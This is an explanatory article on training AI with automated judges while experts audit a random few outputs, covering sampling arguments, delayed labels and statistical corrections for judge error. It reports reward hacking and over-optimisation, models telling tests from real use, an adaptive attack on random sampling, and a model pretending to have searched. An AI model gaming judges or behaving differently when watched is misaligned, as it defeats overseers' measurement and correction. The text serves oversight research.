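# Training AI with automated feedback while humans check a small share of cases

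## What the arrangement is and why human labels are scarce

Automated feedback with limited human checking is a way to train an AI system that produces far more work than qualified people can judge. A program or a second AI model scores nearly every output, the system learns from those scores, and people check a small share of the cases.

If a training run produces 100,000 outputs and an expert needs 20 minutes to judge each one, judging them all would take about 33,000 hours, or some seventeen years of full-time work for one person. Judging one in a hundred would take 333 hours, or roughly two months.

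Real training runs can be much larger. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of how it trained a reasoning model, describes a run of 10,400 steps with 512 outputs at each step, about 5.3 million in all. At 20 minutes per output, experts would have needed 1.8 million hours to check them. Checking can also take longer than 20 minutes. For *OSReward* (2026), Sun, Cheng and colleagues collected human verdicts on 1,019 runs by AI agents that operate a computer through its screen. The work took roughly 800 hours, or about 47 minutes per run, because three people read every run in full and senior reviewers settled the disagreements. The team then had AI models label a training set about a hundred times as large.

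### The training loop

The model being trained is called the *policy*. It is a rule for producing outputs, with internal numbers that training adjusts. One complete output is a *rollout*. According to Calvin University's *Training Pipeline*, an agent's rollout includes its calls to outside tools and the results they return. In *reinforcement learning*, the policy learns from scores on its own attempts, without being shown the right answer.

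The scores come from a *judge*. This may be a program that compares an answer with a known solution or runs code against tests, a general language model with written grading instructions, or a *reward model*, which learns from human judgments to predict how people would score an output. Typically, people pick the better of two responses to the same request, and the reward model learns to give the preferred response the higher number. It can then score responses that no person has read. *Automated feedback* is any score made without a human looking at the case. An *expert label* is a qualified person's judgment of one output, used as the standard that the judge should match.

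The loop runs like this:

1. The policy receives a task and produces several rollouts (16 per question in DeepSeek's run).
2. The judge scores each rollout.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the policy so that the better-scoring rollouts become more likely and the others less likely.
4. The adjusted policy receives new tasks, and the cycle repeats thousands of times.
5. Now and then someone draws a few rollouts and sends them to experts. Their labels go into improving the judge, or into a record of how far it can be trusted.

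Step 3 shows why step 5 matters. In DeepSeek's algorithm, the push that rollout $i$ receives depends on its score $r_i$ relative to the other rollouts for the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average score of all the rollouts for that question, and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of their scores.

Suppose the judge gives 4 of 16 rollouts a score of 1 and the rest 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing rollout gets a push of +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. If the judge passed one of the four by mistake, that rollout still gets +1.73, because the formula doesn't distinguish deserved rewards from undeserved ones. Something outside the automated part of the loop therefore has to identify the mistake.

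This differs from having a human approve every action, where each action waits until somebody agrees to it. Here the rollout is already finished, and the label affects only what the policy does later. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) explains that approval suits training poorly because a learning agent may take too many actions, or take them too fast, for people to check. The arrangement also differs from having a human who may override the system. That person steps in when something looks wrong, so the interventions are a poor guide to how often things go wrong unnoticed.

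The extreme case is training with no human labels on outputs. DeepSeek's 5.3 million rollouts are an example, because rules did all the scoring. But the rules needed correct answers to compare against, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) counts a human-supplied reference answer as human supervision of that task, even when a program does the marking. Reference answers still save human work, because one answer serves every rollout on its question. Open-ended tasks often have no such answer, since many different responses may be good. Developers then have to reuse human judgment across cases, through a judge that applies it, or find another signal, such as what happens in the environment after the agent acts.

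### Cost per case

Human labels are expensive, slow to collect and soon out of date. In *Lecture 7* of a course on these methods, Lambert estimates that one piece of human preference data costs $1 to $10 or more, while the same judgment from an AI model costs less than a cent. Those prices are for ordinary comparisons, and an hour of a specialist's reading costs much more. The accompanying textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a small contract as costing around $500,000 and delivering labels in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. Buyers have to book labellers weeks ahead in areas such as mathematics and coding.

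A human judgment of one model's answer is mostly useful for training that model, whereas a photograph labelled "cat" can train any number of image classifiers. Paul Christiano, then at UC Berkeley, made this point in a 2015 post, *Efficient feedback*. As the algorithm improves, it gives different answers, and somebody has to judge those too. Developers may therefore have to buy labels several times during a single training run.

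Buying many cheap AI labels may not make up for the shortage of human ones. Lambert repeats a rule of thumb from the field that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data has little noise but more bias. Averaging over many labels reduces noise but doesn't remove bias. The rule is folklore, but Sun and colleagues' results fit it. They tested 27 models as judges of computer-use runs and found that wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one. A majority vote among the three best judges gained about one percentage point over the best one alone, because they tended to fail on the same runs.

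How much people can check depends on how much effort is available for each case. Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that this is the central difficulty and that researchers often overlook it. Shlegeris thinks the more important situation is one where an AI takes so many actions that people don't have time to understand them all, although a person could eventually understand any one of them. Discussions of oversight tend to focus instead on an AI whose actions are too subtle for any human to understand. Better techniques are valuable when time is the limit because they reduce the human effort needed to reach a verdict of a given quality.

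A thousand expert hours spread over 100,000 rollouts allow 36 seconds for each, which is useless if a proper reading takes 20 minutes. The same hours allow 3,000 proper readings and leave the other 97,000 rollouts to the judge. Shlegeris raises the possibility that training will shift further in that direction, because if larger models learn more from each label, it may be better to use many fewer labels and spend much more on each. Shlegeris also distinguishes two ways a labelling process can fall short. It may deliver too few labels for the money, or it may deliver them too late to be useful, as with Lambert's weekly batches.

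Shlegeris's view rests partly on a forecast that much of the danger will come from early systems not far above human ability. On this view, a review that used the whole project's budget would very likely catch a dangerous action by such a system, but the review the project can give one action among thousands could easily miss it. The post gives no data for this, though it matches what happened with the computer-use runs. When the three readers disagreed about a run, two senior reviewers went through it together, and this extra effort settled most cases.

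Sometimes extra effort does not improve human labels. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) expects better-chosen judges and better review tools to fall short on tasks of this kind because human judgment itself is the limit. It suggests breaking the task into parts that people can evaluate. Shlegeris acknowledges that for sufficiently subtle actions, the distinction between expensive and impossible review disappears, since a review that costs more than the whole project is also out of reach.

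A sample of expert labels provides information about the cases the experts skipped, as long as they could have judged any one of them. Otherwise, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

### What the human labels are for

The total number of expert labels that a training run can afford is its *label budget*, and several jobs compete for it.

Engineers use some labels to build the automated judge. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a typical procedure. Experts label a reference set, and engineers build a judge to reproduce those labels, measuring its agreement with the experts after each change. They stop when agreement no longer improves or when the judge agrees with the experts about as often as the experts agree with one another. This can take many labels, particularly when the judge is a reward model trained from examples. DeepSeek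 trained its reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 comparison pairs, using preferences generated by another of its own models.

Other human labels measure the judge's error. For *CUA-Universe* (2026), a training environment for computer-using agents, three annotators re-scored 960 runs without seeing the judge's scores. The sample included 30 runs that the judge had accepted and 30 that it had rejected for each of 16 applications. Of the 480 accepted runs, 475 were full successes and five were partial ones. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls dense human feedback throughout training infeasible and reports a much smaller check. Two of its authors scored responses from 24 randomly chosen evaluation steps, and their scores differed from the automated judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is enough to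 rule out a very inaccurate judge, but an average of absolute differences can't distinguish a judge that is always slightly generous from one that errs equally in both directions.

Labels used for training can't safely be reused for measurement. Engineers who repeatedly adjust a judge against one reference set will usually end up with better agreement on that set than on fresh cases. To measure the judge, they need an *audit sample*, which is a set of cases drawn at random for expert labels and kept out of training.

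A third use is to detect when training has gone too far. A policy trained to score well may learn to produce outputs that the judge rates highly but the experts don't. Past some point the judge's score keeps rising while the experts' score falls, which is called *over-optimisation*. DeepSeek met a version of this when it found that longer use of preference-based reward models could lead the policy to exploit them, so it used them only for the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step stage. A single audit at the start of training would miss this problem. Someone has to audit new rollouts from the current policy at intervals, which multiplies the experts' work by the number of audits.

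Rare failures take the most human labels to detect. Suppose that one accepted rollout in a thousand is seriously bad. A random sample of 480 accepted rollouts would contain no such case about 62% of the time, so the clean result in *CUA-Universe* is reassuring about the average but compatible with that failure rate. At that rate, a run with 100,000 accepted rollouts would contain about 100 seriously bad ones.

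The number of human labels a training run needs depends on what they are used for. A few hundred may give a fair estimate of a judge's average accuracy, while training a reward model can take tens of thousands of comparisons. The number needed to find rare failures depends on how rare a failure can be and still matter.

### Where the idea comes from

Christiano's *Efficient feedback* already describes most parts of this arrangement. It proposes training an evaluator to predict human ratings and using that evaluator to train the main system, with both learning in parallel. Christiano and others tested a version of this on human preferences in 2017. *Efficient feedback* also proposes directing human attention to the most informative cases. Christiano saw a reason to collect comparisons rather than absolute scores, because the standard should rise as the system improves, and comparing two current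 answers raises it without anyone having to readjust the scale.

A 2016 essay by Christiano defined the problem more precisely as *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, and Amodei and colleagues adopted this formulation the same year. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes (an episode is one rollout), but it is judged on its performance in all of them. In the random version, the labeled episodes are chosen at random. Christiano's counterfactual oversight scheme builds on the same idea. People review a few randomly chosen decisions, and the system acts as it predicts they would have wanted. In the active version, the agent requests the labels it expects to learn most from.

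The baseline for either version is to discard the unlabelled episodes and learn from the rest, which is very slow. A better method would use the labels to find easily checked signals that predict the true reward, and to learn when those signals are reliable. Amodei and colleagues give the example of an office-cleaning robot whose true reward is a detailed human inspection. The robot might learn that asking "is the room clean?" predicts the inspection result well, and that checking for visible dirt is even easier. If it hid the mess under a rug, the easy signal would no longer predict the inspection result, so occasional inspections give the robot a reason not to do this. As a first experiment, they proposed labelling a random 10% of episodes in a simple control task, such as balancing a pole, and seeing whether the agent learns nearly as fast as it does with every episode labelled.

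In the active version, Amodei and colleagues want the agent to limit both its label requests and its total training time. One simple way to combine the two is to add the number of episodes to 1,000 times the number of labelled episodes, with a lower total being better. A method that needs 100,000 episodes and 1,000 labels scores 1.1 million. One that needs twice as many episodes but half as many labels scores 700,000, which is better. The factor of 1,000 is only illustrative and represents the burden of a label relative to an episode. A project whose labels each take 47 minutes might use a higher factor.

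Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, work they first presented at a 2016 workshop, put the price into the agent's own objective. In their simplest setting the agent chooses repeatedly among several options with unknown average payoffs, and sees the payoff of a choice only if it pays a fixed cost $c$. It tries to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(\mu^* - R_t + cQ_t\right)\right]$$

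where $\mu^*$ is the average payoff of the best option, $R_t$ the payoff the agent got in round $t$, and $Q_t$ is 1 if it paid to look and 0 if it didn't. The best strategy is to pay for a while and then stop for good. Once the agent declines to look, it knows no more in the next round than in this one and has fewer rounds left in which to use what it might learn, so looking can only have lost value.

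That result depends on average payoffs staying constant. In the training loop, the policy keeps changing, so a judge that was accurate on last month's rollouts may be wrong about this month's. A developer who stops buying labels early has no way to find out.

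## Why checking a random few can stand in for checking all

A developer who keeps paying experts to label a few rollouts needs a reason to think their verdicts also hold for the many that nobody reads. Christiano's counterfactual oversight provides one. He described it for systems already in use, such as software that trades assets or runs heavy machinery, but the reasoning also applies to training.

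### The human in the counterfactual loop

*Human in counterfactual loop* describes a system that tosses a biased coin whenever it needs human feedback on a decision. In Christiano's example, the coin comes up heads once in 100,000 tosses on average. The system sends the case and its context to a person only if the coin comes up heads. Whatever the result, it predicts what the person would say if the coin came up heads, and it acts on that prediction. The person's answer may arrive long after the decision, because the system never waits for it.

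A system that makes ten million decisions a day would send about 100 of them, chosen at random, to human reviewers. If each review takes four hours, that is 400 hours of work, or a day's work for 50 people. Approving every decision at a minute each would take around 21,000 people. Because the reviews aren't urgent, people can spend hours on a decision the system made in a second, and a panel can review it if one person's judgment isn't good enough.

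Christiano gives two reasons to keep the probability of consulting a person above zero, even when the system can act on predictions: reviewers need practice, and the predictor needs real verdicts to learn from. How many verdicts it needs depends on how much it has already learned about people. Someone who hears "please be careful with those boxes" can guess that the speaker would object to dropping them, without having seen one dropped. A weaker predictor needs many direct examples, though similar systems can share them.

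In the training loop, the judge takes the predictor's part, and experts' verdicts on a random few rollouts go to correct it.

### The argument

Spelled out, the case for relying on a random few has five premises:

1. The choice of cases to review is random, and the system cannot foresee it.
2. The reviewed cases therefore have the same distribution as the rest.
3. The system does well on the reviewed cases.
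4. The labels are right.
5. Good average behaviour is enough.

Therefore the system does well enough on the unreviewed cases too.

The step from premise 1 to premise 2 is a matter of probability. Let $Z$ stand for everything about a case, including what the system did, and let $C$ be 1 on heads and 0 on tails. If the coin is independent of the case, then

$$P(Z \mid C=1) = P(Z \mid C=0)$$

If 2% of all decisions are bad, then on average 2% of the reviewed ones are bad too. This holds however the system works inside, even for a system that would behave better if it knew someone was looking. The argument is unusually strong for one about AI behaviour, but it depends entirely on cases being picked for review at random, regardless of what is in them.

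### Guessing which cases people will review

A system that can tell which cases people will review can do well on those and badly on the others. Current language models are good at this kind of distinction. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of safety or ability tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a similar question. It classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It relied mostly on format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. Both studies asked the models outright, so they measured an ability that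 a model may not use unprompted. But a developer who sends experts only the rollouts from one special set of tasks is relying on the model being trained not to use it.

The remedy is to draw the cases for human checking after the system has acted. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano makes this the defining feature of the scheme. People may label any case, but whether they will isn't decided until the system has finished with it, so the case can't contain a clue that it will be checked. This is easy to arrange in training, where the developer can store finished rollouts and draw from them.

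The policy may still suspect that someone is watching, but this matters less if it is equally suspicious in reviewed and unreviewed cases. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, makes this point about tests before release. If the test tasks have the same distribution as the tasks in use, the model will be equally suspicious in both, and the tests will still represent use. Williams and colleagues came close to this condition by sampling real conversations at random and having the model write a new version of the next response. On all three of their measures of test awareness, the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic.

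A system can also defeat random checking more slowly, by finding out which of its past cases people reviewed and choosing its later behaviour accordingly. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling* (Ben-Eliezer and Yogev, 2019) describes a simple attack of this kind. An opponent submits numbers between 0 and 1, a fair random process keeps some of them as a sample, and the opponent sees each result before choosing the next number. The opponent starts with 0.5. If the process keeps it, the next number is the middle of the upper half, and otherwise the middle of the lower half. The opponent keeps halving the range in this way. Each new number is larger than all the sampled ones so far and smaller than all the unsampled ones, so the final sample consists of the smallest numbers in the stream. Although each random choice was independent of the number it decided on, the later numbers depended on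 the earlier choices, which made the sample useless for estimating, say, the median.

Fortunately the attack needs absurdly fine distinctions between cases. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev also prove that a large enough sample holds up against any such opponent. Suppose the sample has to reproduce the shares of cases in a list of categories $\mathcal{R}$ (bad outputs, bad outputs longer than a page, and so on), each to within $\varepsilon$, with a probability of failure of at most $\delta$. For a method that keeps a uniform sample of fixed size as the cases stream past, it is enough to have

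$$k \ge \frac{2\left(\ln|\mathcal{R}| + \ln(2/\delta)\right)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

cases in the sample. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.05, one category takes about 2,950 labels and a thousand categories take about 8,480. Ordinary estimates need far fewer, since these figures allow for an opponent who sees every draw. The protection does run out if the list of categories is too rich for the sample. Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification*, locate the boundary exactly: large samples stay representative for those families of categories that a learner could master one case at a time against an opponent, and for no others.

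An audit sample largely avoids this problem. The policy never trains on the audit labels, so it gets almost no information about which cases the developer drew.

### Labels collected beforehand

Developers usually collect cases, label them, train on them and then deploy the system. According to *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), most training on human preferences still uses a dataset gathered in advance. Premise 2 does not hold for such a dataset, because the labelled cases come from an earlier time and often from a different policy.

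Suppose a company trains a judge to predict whether its senior engineers would accept a bug fix. The engineers label 1,000 old fixes, half of them good. Of the 500 good fixes, 490 came with a new test file, as did 10 of the 500 bad ones. A judge that looks only for a test file will agree with the engineers on 98% of the fixes. Holding back some of the labelled fixes to check the judge doesn't expose the problem, because the same coincidence is present in those fixes.

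The company now trains a policy against this judge. Soon the policy attaches a test file to every fix, but 40% of the fixes are bad. The judge accepts all of them, and the company's records still show 98% agreement. If the engineers had instead labelled 50 fixes drawn at random from each day's 10,000, they would have disagreed with the judge about 20 times on the first day. Within a week they would have had about 140 bad fixes that came with test files. A judge retrained on those would have to rely on a better signal, such as whether the test runs the code that changed.

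Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, saw this happen in video games. In one variant of their experiment, they trained the reward model only on comparisons between short clips of play from the start of training. On *Pong*, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. This happened because the early clips did not contain the situations that the later policy brought about. Bad labels weren't the cause, since a program with access to the true score made the comparisons in this test. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback in general has to be "intertwined" with training.

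Each label can also be more useful when it compares answers from the current policy. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a nine-billion-parameter language model. One version collected every comparison from the starting model, while the others collected comparisons from the model as it changed. The best of these updated the model after every 64 comparisons and needed fewer than 20,000 to match what the first version achieved with 200,000. Some of the gain came from picking informative pairs of answers, so random selection alone wouldn't deliver all of it. The study also used a larger model, trained on real people's choices, in place of human labelers.

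Drawing real cases at random isn't quite enough if they differ from real use in some other way. Williams and colleagues drew conversations uniformly from real traffic and regenerated the responses. For behaviours whose frequency changed by at least half, their method predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, against 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts, where they could compare the two. But it badly missed one behaviour that they call calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The method forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real figure was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the software in which they regenerated the responses and the software in real use. Without those differences, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. In a training run,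 it is safest to label the same rollouts that the policy learned from, without regenerating anything.

Christiano concedes that the strict version of counterfactual oversight is usually "overkill". Most projects can keep collecting some labels while the system is in use, retrain now and then, and try to keep the labelled cases similar to the real ones. Christiano would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographically secure random number generator to choose which cases to label. The strict version is useful mainly for testing whether learning from human labels can work in principle. If a nearly foolproof method is practical, then changing conditions and spurious cues are unlikely to rule out such learning altogether, and people can look for a less demanding method that works.

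### Labels that arrive late

A verdict that arrives a week later still fairly measures the policy that produced the rollout, but the current policy may be quite different by then, especially since training tends to push it towards the judge's mistakes.

Christiano's *low stakes alignment* includes this delay in a formal goal. Let $T$ be the total number of decisions and $\rho$ the largest loss that any one of them can cause. Let $k$ be the latency, the number of decisions made before a model trained on a given case can take over. The goal is to keep the total loss, relative to a system that behaves as intended, at most on the order of $\rho k\sqrt{T}$. Since $\sqrt{T}$ grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per decision would then shrink towards zero as $T$ grows.

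"Eventually" can be a very long time. At ten million decisions a day and a week's delay, $k$ is 70 million, and the bound is worse than the trivial one, $\rho T$, until $T$ passes $k^2$, which would take over a million years. So the bound gives no useful guarantee for a fast system with slow reviewers.

Results for a simpler problem are more encouraging. A learner chooses repeatedly among $N$ options and hears about each payoff late. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that delay merely adds to the loss if the payoffs follow fixed probabilities, but multiplies it if they can change arbitrarily. For the arbitrary case, *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) gives the best achievable loss as being of the order of

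$$\sqrt{NT} + \sqrt{D}$$

where $D$ is the sum of all the delays. If every payoff arrives $k$ rounds late, $D$ is $kT$, and the delay costs about $\sqrt{k/T}$ per round. Leaving constant factors aside, a learner that runs for a hundred times the length of the delay loses about a tenth of the maximum to lateness. With a one-week delay that takes about two years, which is far longer than most training runs. A developer who can't speed up the reviews can get some of the same benefit by updating the policy more slowly, so that fewer changes happen between a rollout and its label.

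### Too few reviews

The reviews can establish only premise 3, and a small number of them establishes rather little. If 3% of the system's decisions are bad, a day's 100 reviews will still all come back clean about 5% of the time. One clean day therefore doesn't rule out a 3% failure rate, which at ten million decisions a day means 300,000 bad ones. After a clean month, with 3,000 reviews, the highest failure rate not ruled out is about 0.1%, or 10,000 bad decisions a day, provided the system stayed the same all month.

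The number of reviews matters here, and their share of the total hardly does. A hundred clean reviews out of ten million decisions are practically as informative as a hundred out of 100,000. The same is true of learning from labels. *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning* (2019) considers a learner that must do nearly as well as the best of $K$ candidate rules over $T$ decisions while seeing only $n$ labels. In the worst case, its total shortfall is at least

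$$0.36\,T\sqrt{\frac{\alpha \log(K-1)}{n}}$$

where $\alpha$ reflects how much the losses vary. Dividing by $T$ gives the shortfall per decision, and $T$ drops out. Halving that minimum takes four times as many labels, whatever the number of decisions.

This helps large systems, because ten times as many decisions don't require ten times as many reviewers to reach the same average quality. It also limits how far a developer can cut the probability of review for a small system. A system that makes 10,000 decisions a day would get one review every ten days, on average, at Christiano's review probability of 0.001%.

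Christiano argues that a good learner can cope with the shortage of labels because it gets much of what it needs from unlabelled cases and general knowledge. *Online guarantees and AI control* explains that theoretical guarantees can allow for this if they compare the learner with methods that also learn well from few labels. Such a guarantee only means that the learner will perform close to the best method in the comparison, so the developer still needs reviews to find out whether that is good enough.

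A developer can use each label from a random review first to test the system and then to train it, which a fixed reference set doesn't allow. The test is fair because the system makes its prediction before the label exists. Once the developer has trained the system on that label, the same case can't be used to test the retrained version.

### Whose verdict, and how bad the worst case is

Premise 4 fails whenever the reviewers are wrong, since a random sample shows only how well the system matches their verdicts. Reviewers can at least work in a way that keeps the system from influencing those verdicts. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, restates Christiano's scheme and explicitly requires people to produce each label without seeing the system's prediction. A reviewer who sees the prediction may simply go along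 with it, which would make it self-confirming. In the training loop, experts have to read the rollout, but they don't have to see the judge's score, and the annotators for *CUA-Universe* didn't see it. In the discussion under the post, Wei Dai accepted that this isn't a complete defence, because a system that aims to make its predictions match the labels might still try to change the labels.

Premise 5 is an assumption about the task. Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if nobody cares much about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour over long periods matters. Such a situation can still be dangerous, because things may get worse through thousands of small steps that people don't understand. But no single decision can do serious damage before the next round of retraining.

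Random review offers very little protection when one decision can do such damage, even if the other premises hold. Suppose one decision in ten million is disastrous, and the system makes about one such decision a day. At Christiano's rate, each has a one in 100,000 chance of being reviewed, so reviewers would take about 270 years on average to find the first. Much heavier sampling may not be enough either. Williams and colleagues say that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. The chance of including even one such failure is just under 10%.

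Training usually fits premise 5 better than deployment does. If the policy acts in an isolated test environment, a terrible rollout does little harm, and if the judge passes it by mistake, the policy gets one undeserved reward among thousands. Once deployed, the model may work where a single mistake does serious harm, and a good average over its training rollouts is only weak evidence that it won't make one.

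## Measuring an automated judge with a small human sample

A developer can estimate how often the policy's outputs are good from a random sample of expert labels. If the judge has scored the same cases, the sample also reveals the judge's errors, which the developer can use to correct its scores on the cases that nobody read. The resulting estimate can be more precise than one based on the labels alone, although the gain is usually modest for new and capable models.

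### Agreement and bias

Suppose a training run has produced 100,000 rollouts, and experts would pass 60% of them if they read them all. The judge passes every good rollout, but it also passes a quarter of the bad ones. Out of every 1,000 rollouts, the verdicts look like this:

| | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts pass | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Experts reject | 100 | 300 | 400 |
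| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The *agreement rate* is the share of cases on which the judge and the experts give the same verdict, here 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. But the judge passes 70% of the cases, while the experts pass 60%. This ten-point difference is the *judge bias*, the judge's average score minus the experts' average score on the same cases.

A different judge could agree with the experts just as often and have no bias. If it wrongly passed 50 bad rollouts and wrongly rejected 50 good ones, the errors would cancel out and it would report 60%. Let $FP$ be the share of all cases that are false positives (bad outputs that the judge passes) and $FN$ the share that are false negatives (good outputs that it rejects). Then

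$$\text{agreement} = 1-(FP+FN), \qquad \text{bias} = FP-FN$$

With 90% agreement, the judge's bias can therefore be anywhere from minus ten to plus ten points, as long as there are enough good or bad outputs for it to get wrong. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) point out in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that the judge might overrate one model by ten points and underrate another by ten, so only a true difference of more than 20 points would guarantee the right order. Leading models often differ by just a few points, so a developer would need more than 99% agreement on each model to be sure of ranking them correctly from the judge's scores alone.

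A weak judge can reverse a ranking of models. For example, a judge might mark yes-or-no answers by comparing them with its own, which are right 80% of the time. If the models it marks get all of those questions right and some of the others, a model with 90% accuracy matches the judge on the 80% that both get right and the 10% that both get wrong, so it scores 90%. A model with 95% accuracy scores 85%, and a perfect model scores 80%. Dorner and colleagues illustrated the effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They corrected some of Claude Sonnet's wrong answers to create fictitious better models, and had GPT-4 mark them all. In a more realistic test, the judge was a Llama model that answers 79% of MMLU correctly, and it got the order of the ten leading models badly wrong.

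Sensitivity and specificity measure the judge's two kinds of error separately. *Sensitivity* is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and *specificity* is the share of bad outputs that it rejects. The judge in the table has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 75%. Even if both stay fixed during training, the bias changes as the policy improves. Once 90% of the rollouts are good, the same judge passes 92.5%, so its bias falls from 10 points to 2.5. Its pass rate would rise by 22.5 points, from 70% to 92.5%, while the true share of good rollouts rose by 30 points, from 60% to 90%.

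### Correcting with the judge's error rates

The judge's pass rate $P$ consists of the good outputs it rightly passes and the bad ones it wrongly passes. If $\theta$ is the true pass rate, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity, then

$$P = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{P+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for AI judges. With 200 labels, it works like this:

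1. The developer draws 200 of the 100,000 rollouts at random. Experts pass 116 and reject 84.
2. The judge had passed all 116 good rollouts and 22 of the 84 bad ones. That makes its estimated sensitivity 1 and its specificity 62/84, or 0.738.
3. Over all 100,000 rollouts, the judge passes 70%.
4. The corrected pass rate is (0.70 + 0.738 − 1) / (1 + 0.738 − 1), or 59.4%.

The labels alone would have given 116/200, or 58%, so in this case the judge's scores moved the estimate closer to the true 60%.

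The estimate still has a margin of error, because 200 labels only roughly determine the error rates. When the judge has scored a very large number of rollouts, the variance is about

$$\frac{1}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}\left[(1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

where $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of bad and good outputs among the labelled ones. For the judge in the table, 200 labels typically give a 95% interval of about ±5.1 points, compared with ±6.8 from the labels alone.

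With a weaker judge, the correction can give a less precise estimate than averaging the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If 40% of the outputs are good, it passes 54%. Correcting this with 200 labels gives an interval of about ±9.3 points, so the developer would do better to ignore the judge and average the labels. For a judge that is equally good at recognising good and bad outputs, the correction can beat plain averaging only if the judge is right more than 85% of the time and the pass rate is near a half. Lee and colleagues checked seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two anonymous models' answers, and none was good enough. Claude Opus 4.6 came close, so newer models may be good enough. On AlpacaEval, which is easier for the judge, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

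The problem comes from the denominator, $q_0+q_1-1$, known as Youden's $J$. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a $J$ of only 0.09 when Mistral Large judged the answers of Google's Gemma 3 12B to biology questions. Dividing by 0.09 makes any error in the numerator about 11 times as large. In the same study, correcting two models' scores with one shared set of error rates led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better. Reusing old labels carries the same risk.

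### Correcting with the average gap

*Prediction-powered inference* doesn't need the two error rates. It adds the average human-minus-judge gap on the labelled cases to the judge's average on all the others:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}} s_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labelled}} (y_j - s_j)$$

Here $s$ is the judge's score, $y$ is the expert's, $n$ is the number of labelled cases and $N$ is the number of cases with only a judge score. In the sample of 200, the experts passed 58% and the judge passed 69%, so the average expert score minus the average judge score is −11 points. Adding this to the judge's 70% pass rate on the other rollouts gives an estimated expert pass rate of 59%.

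Reordering the sum shows why this helps. The experts passed 58% of the sample. The judge passed 69% of it but 70% of the rest, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly worse rollouts than average. The method therefore raises the experts' figure by one percentage point, to 59%.

If the judge is unreliable, a full adjustment may add more noise than it removes. The developer can multiply the adjustment by a weight $\lambda$:

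$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar y + \lambda(\bar S - \bar s)$$

where $\bar y$ and $\bar s$ are the experts' and the judge's averages on the labelled cases and $\bar S$ is the judge's average on the others. A weight of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight for the judge in the table is 0.86, which gives an interval of about ±4.1 points, compared with ±5.1 for the correction from error rates. Fiedler reports that a January 2026 comparison by Chen and colleagues also found the weighted method more efficient. With the best weight it is never less precise than averaging the labels, though a developer has to estimate that weight, and an estimate from few labels can be poor.

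Prediction-powered inference requires the average gap to be the same in the labelled sample as in the other cases, which is true, apart from chance, if the sample is random. It can go wrong if the developer uses an old reference set with equal numbers of good and bad outputs. The judge in the table wrongly passes a quarter of the bad ones, so the average gap in that set is −12.5 points and the estimate is 57.5%, however many labels the set contains. The correction from error rates still gives 60% because it allows for a different mix of good and bad outputs, but it assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the reference set as on the other cases. With a fresh random sample, prediction-powered inference is usually the better choice.

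### How many labels the judge can save

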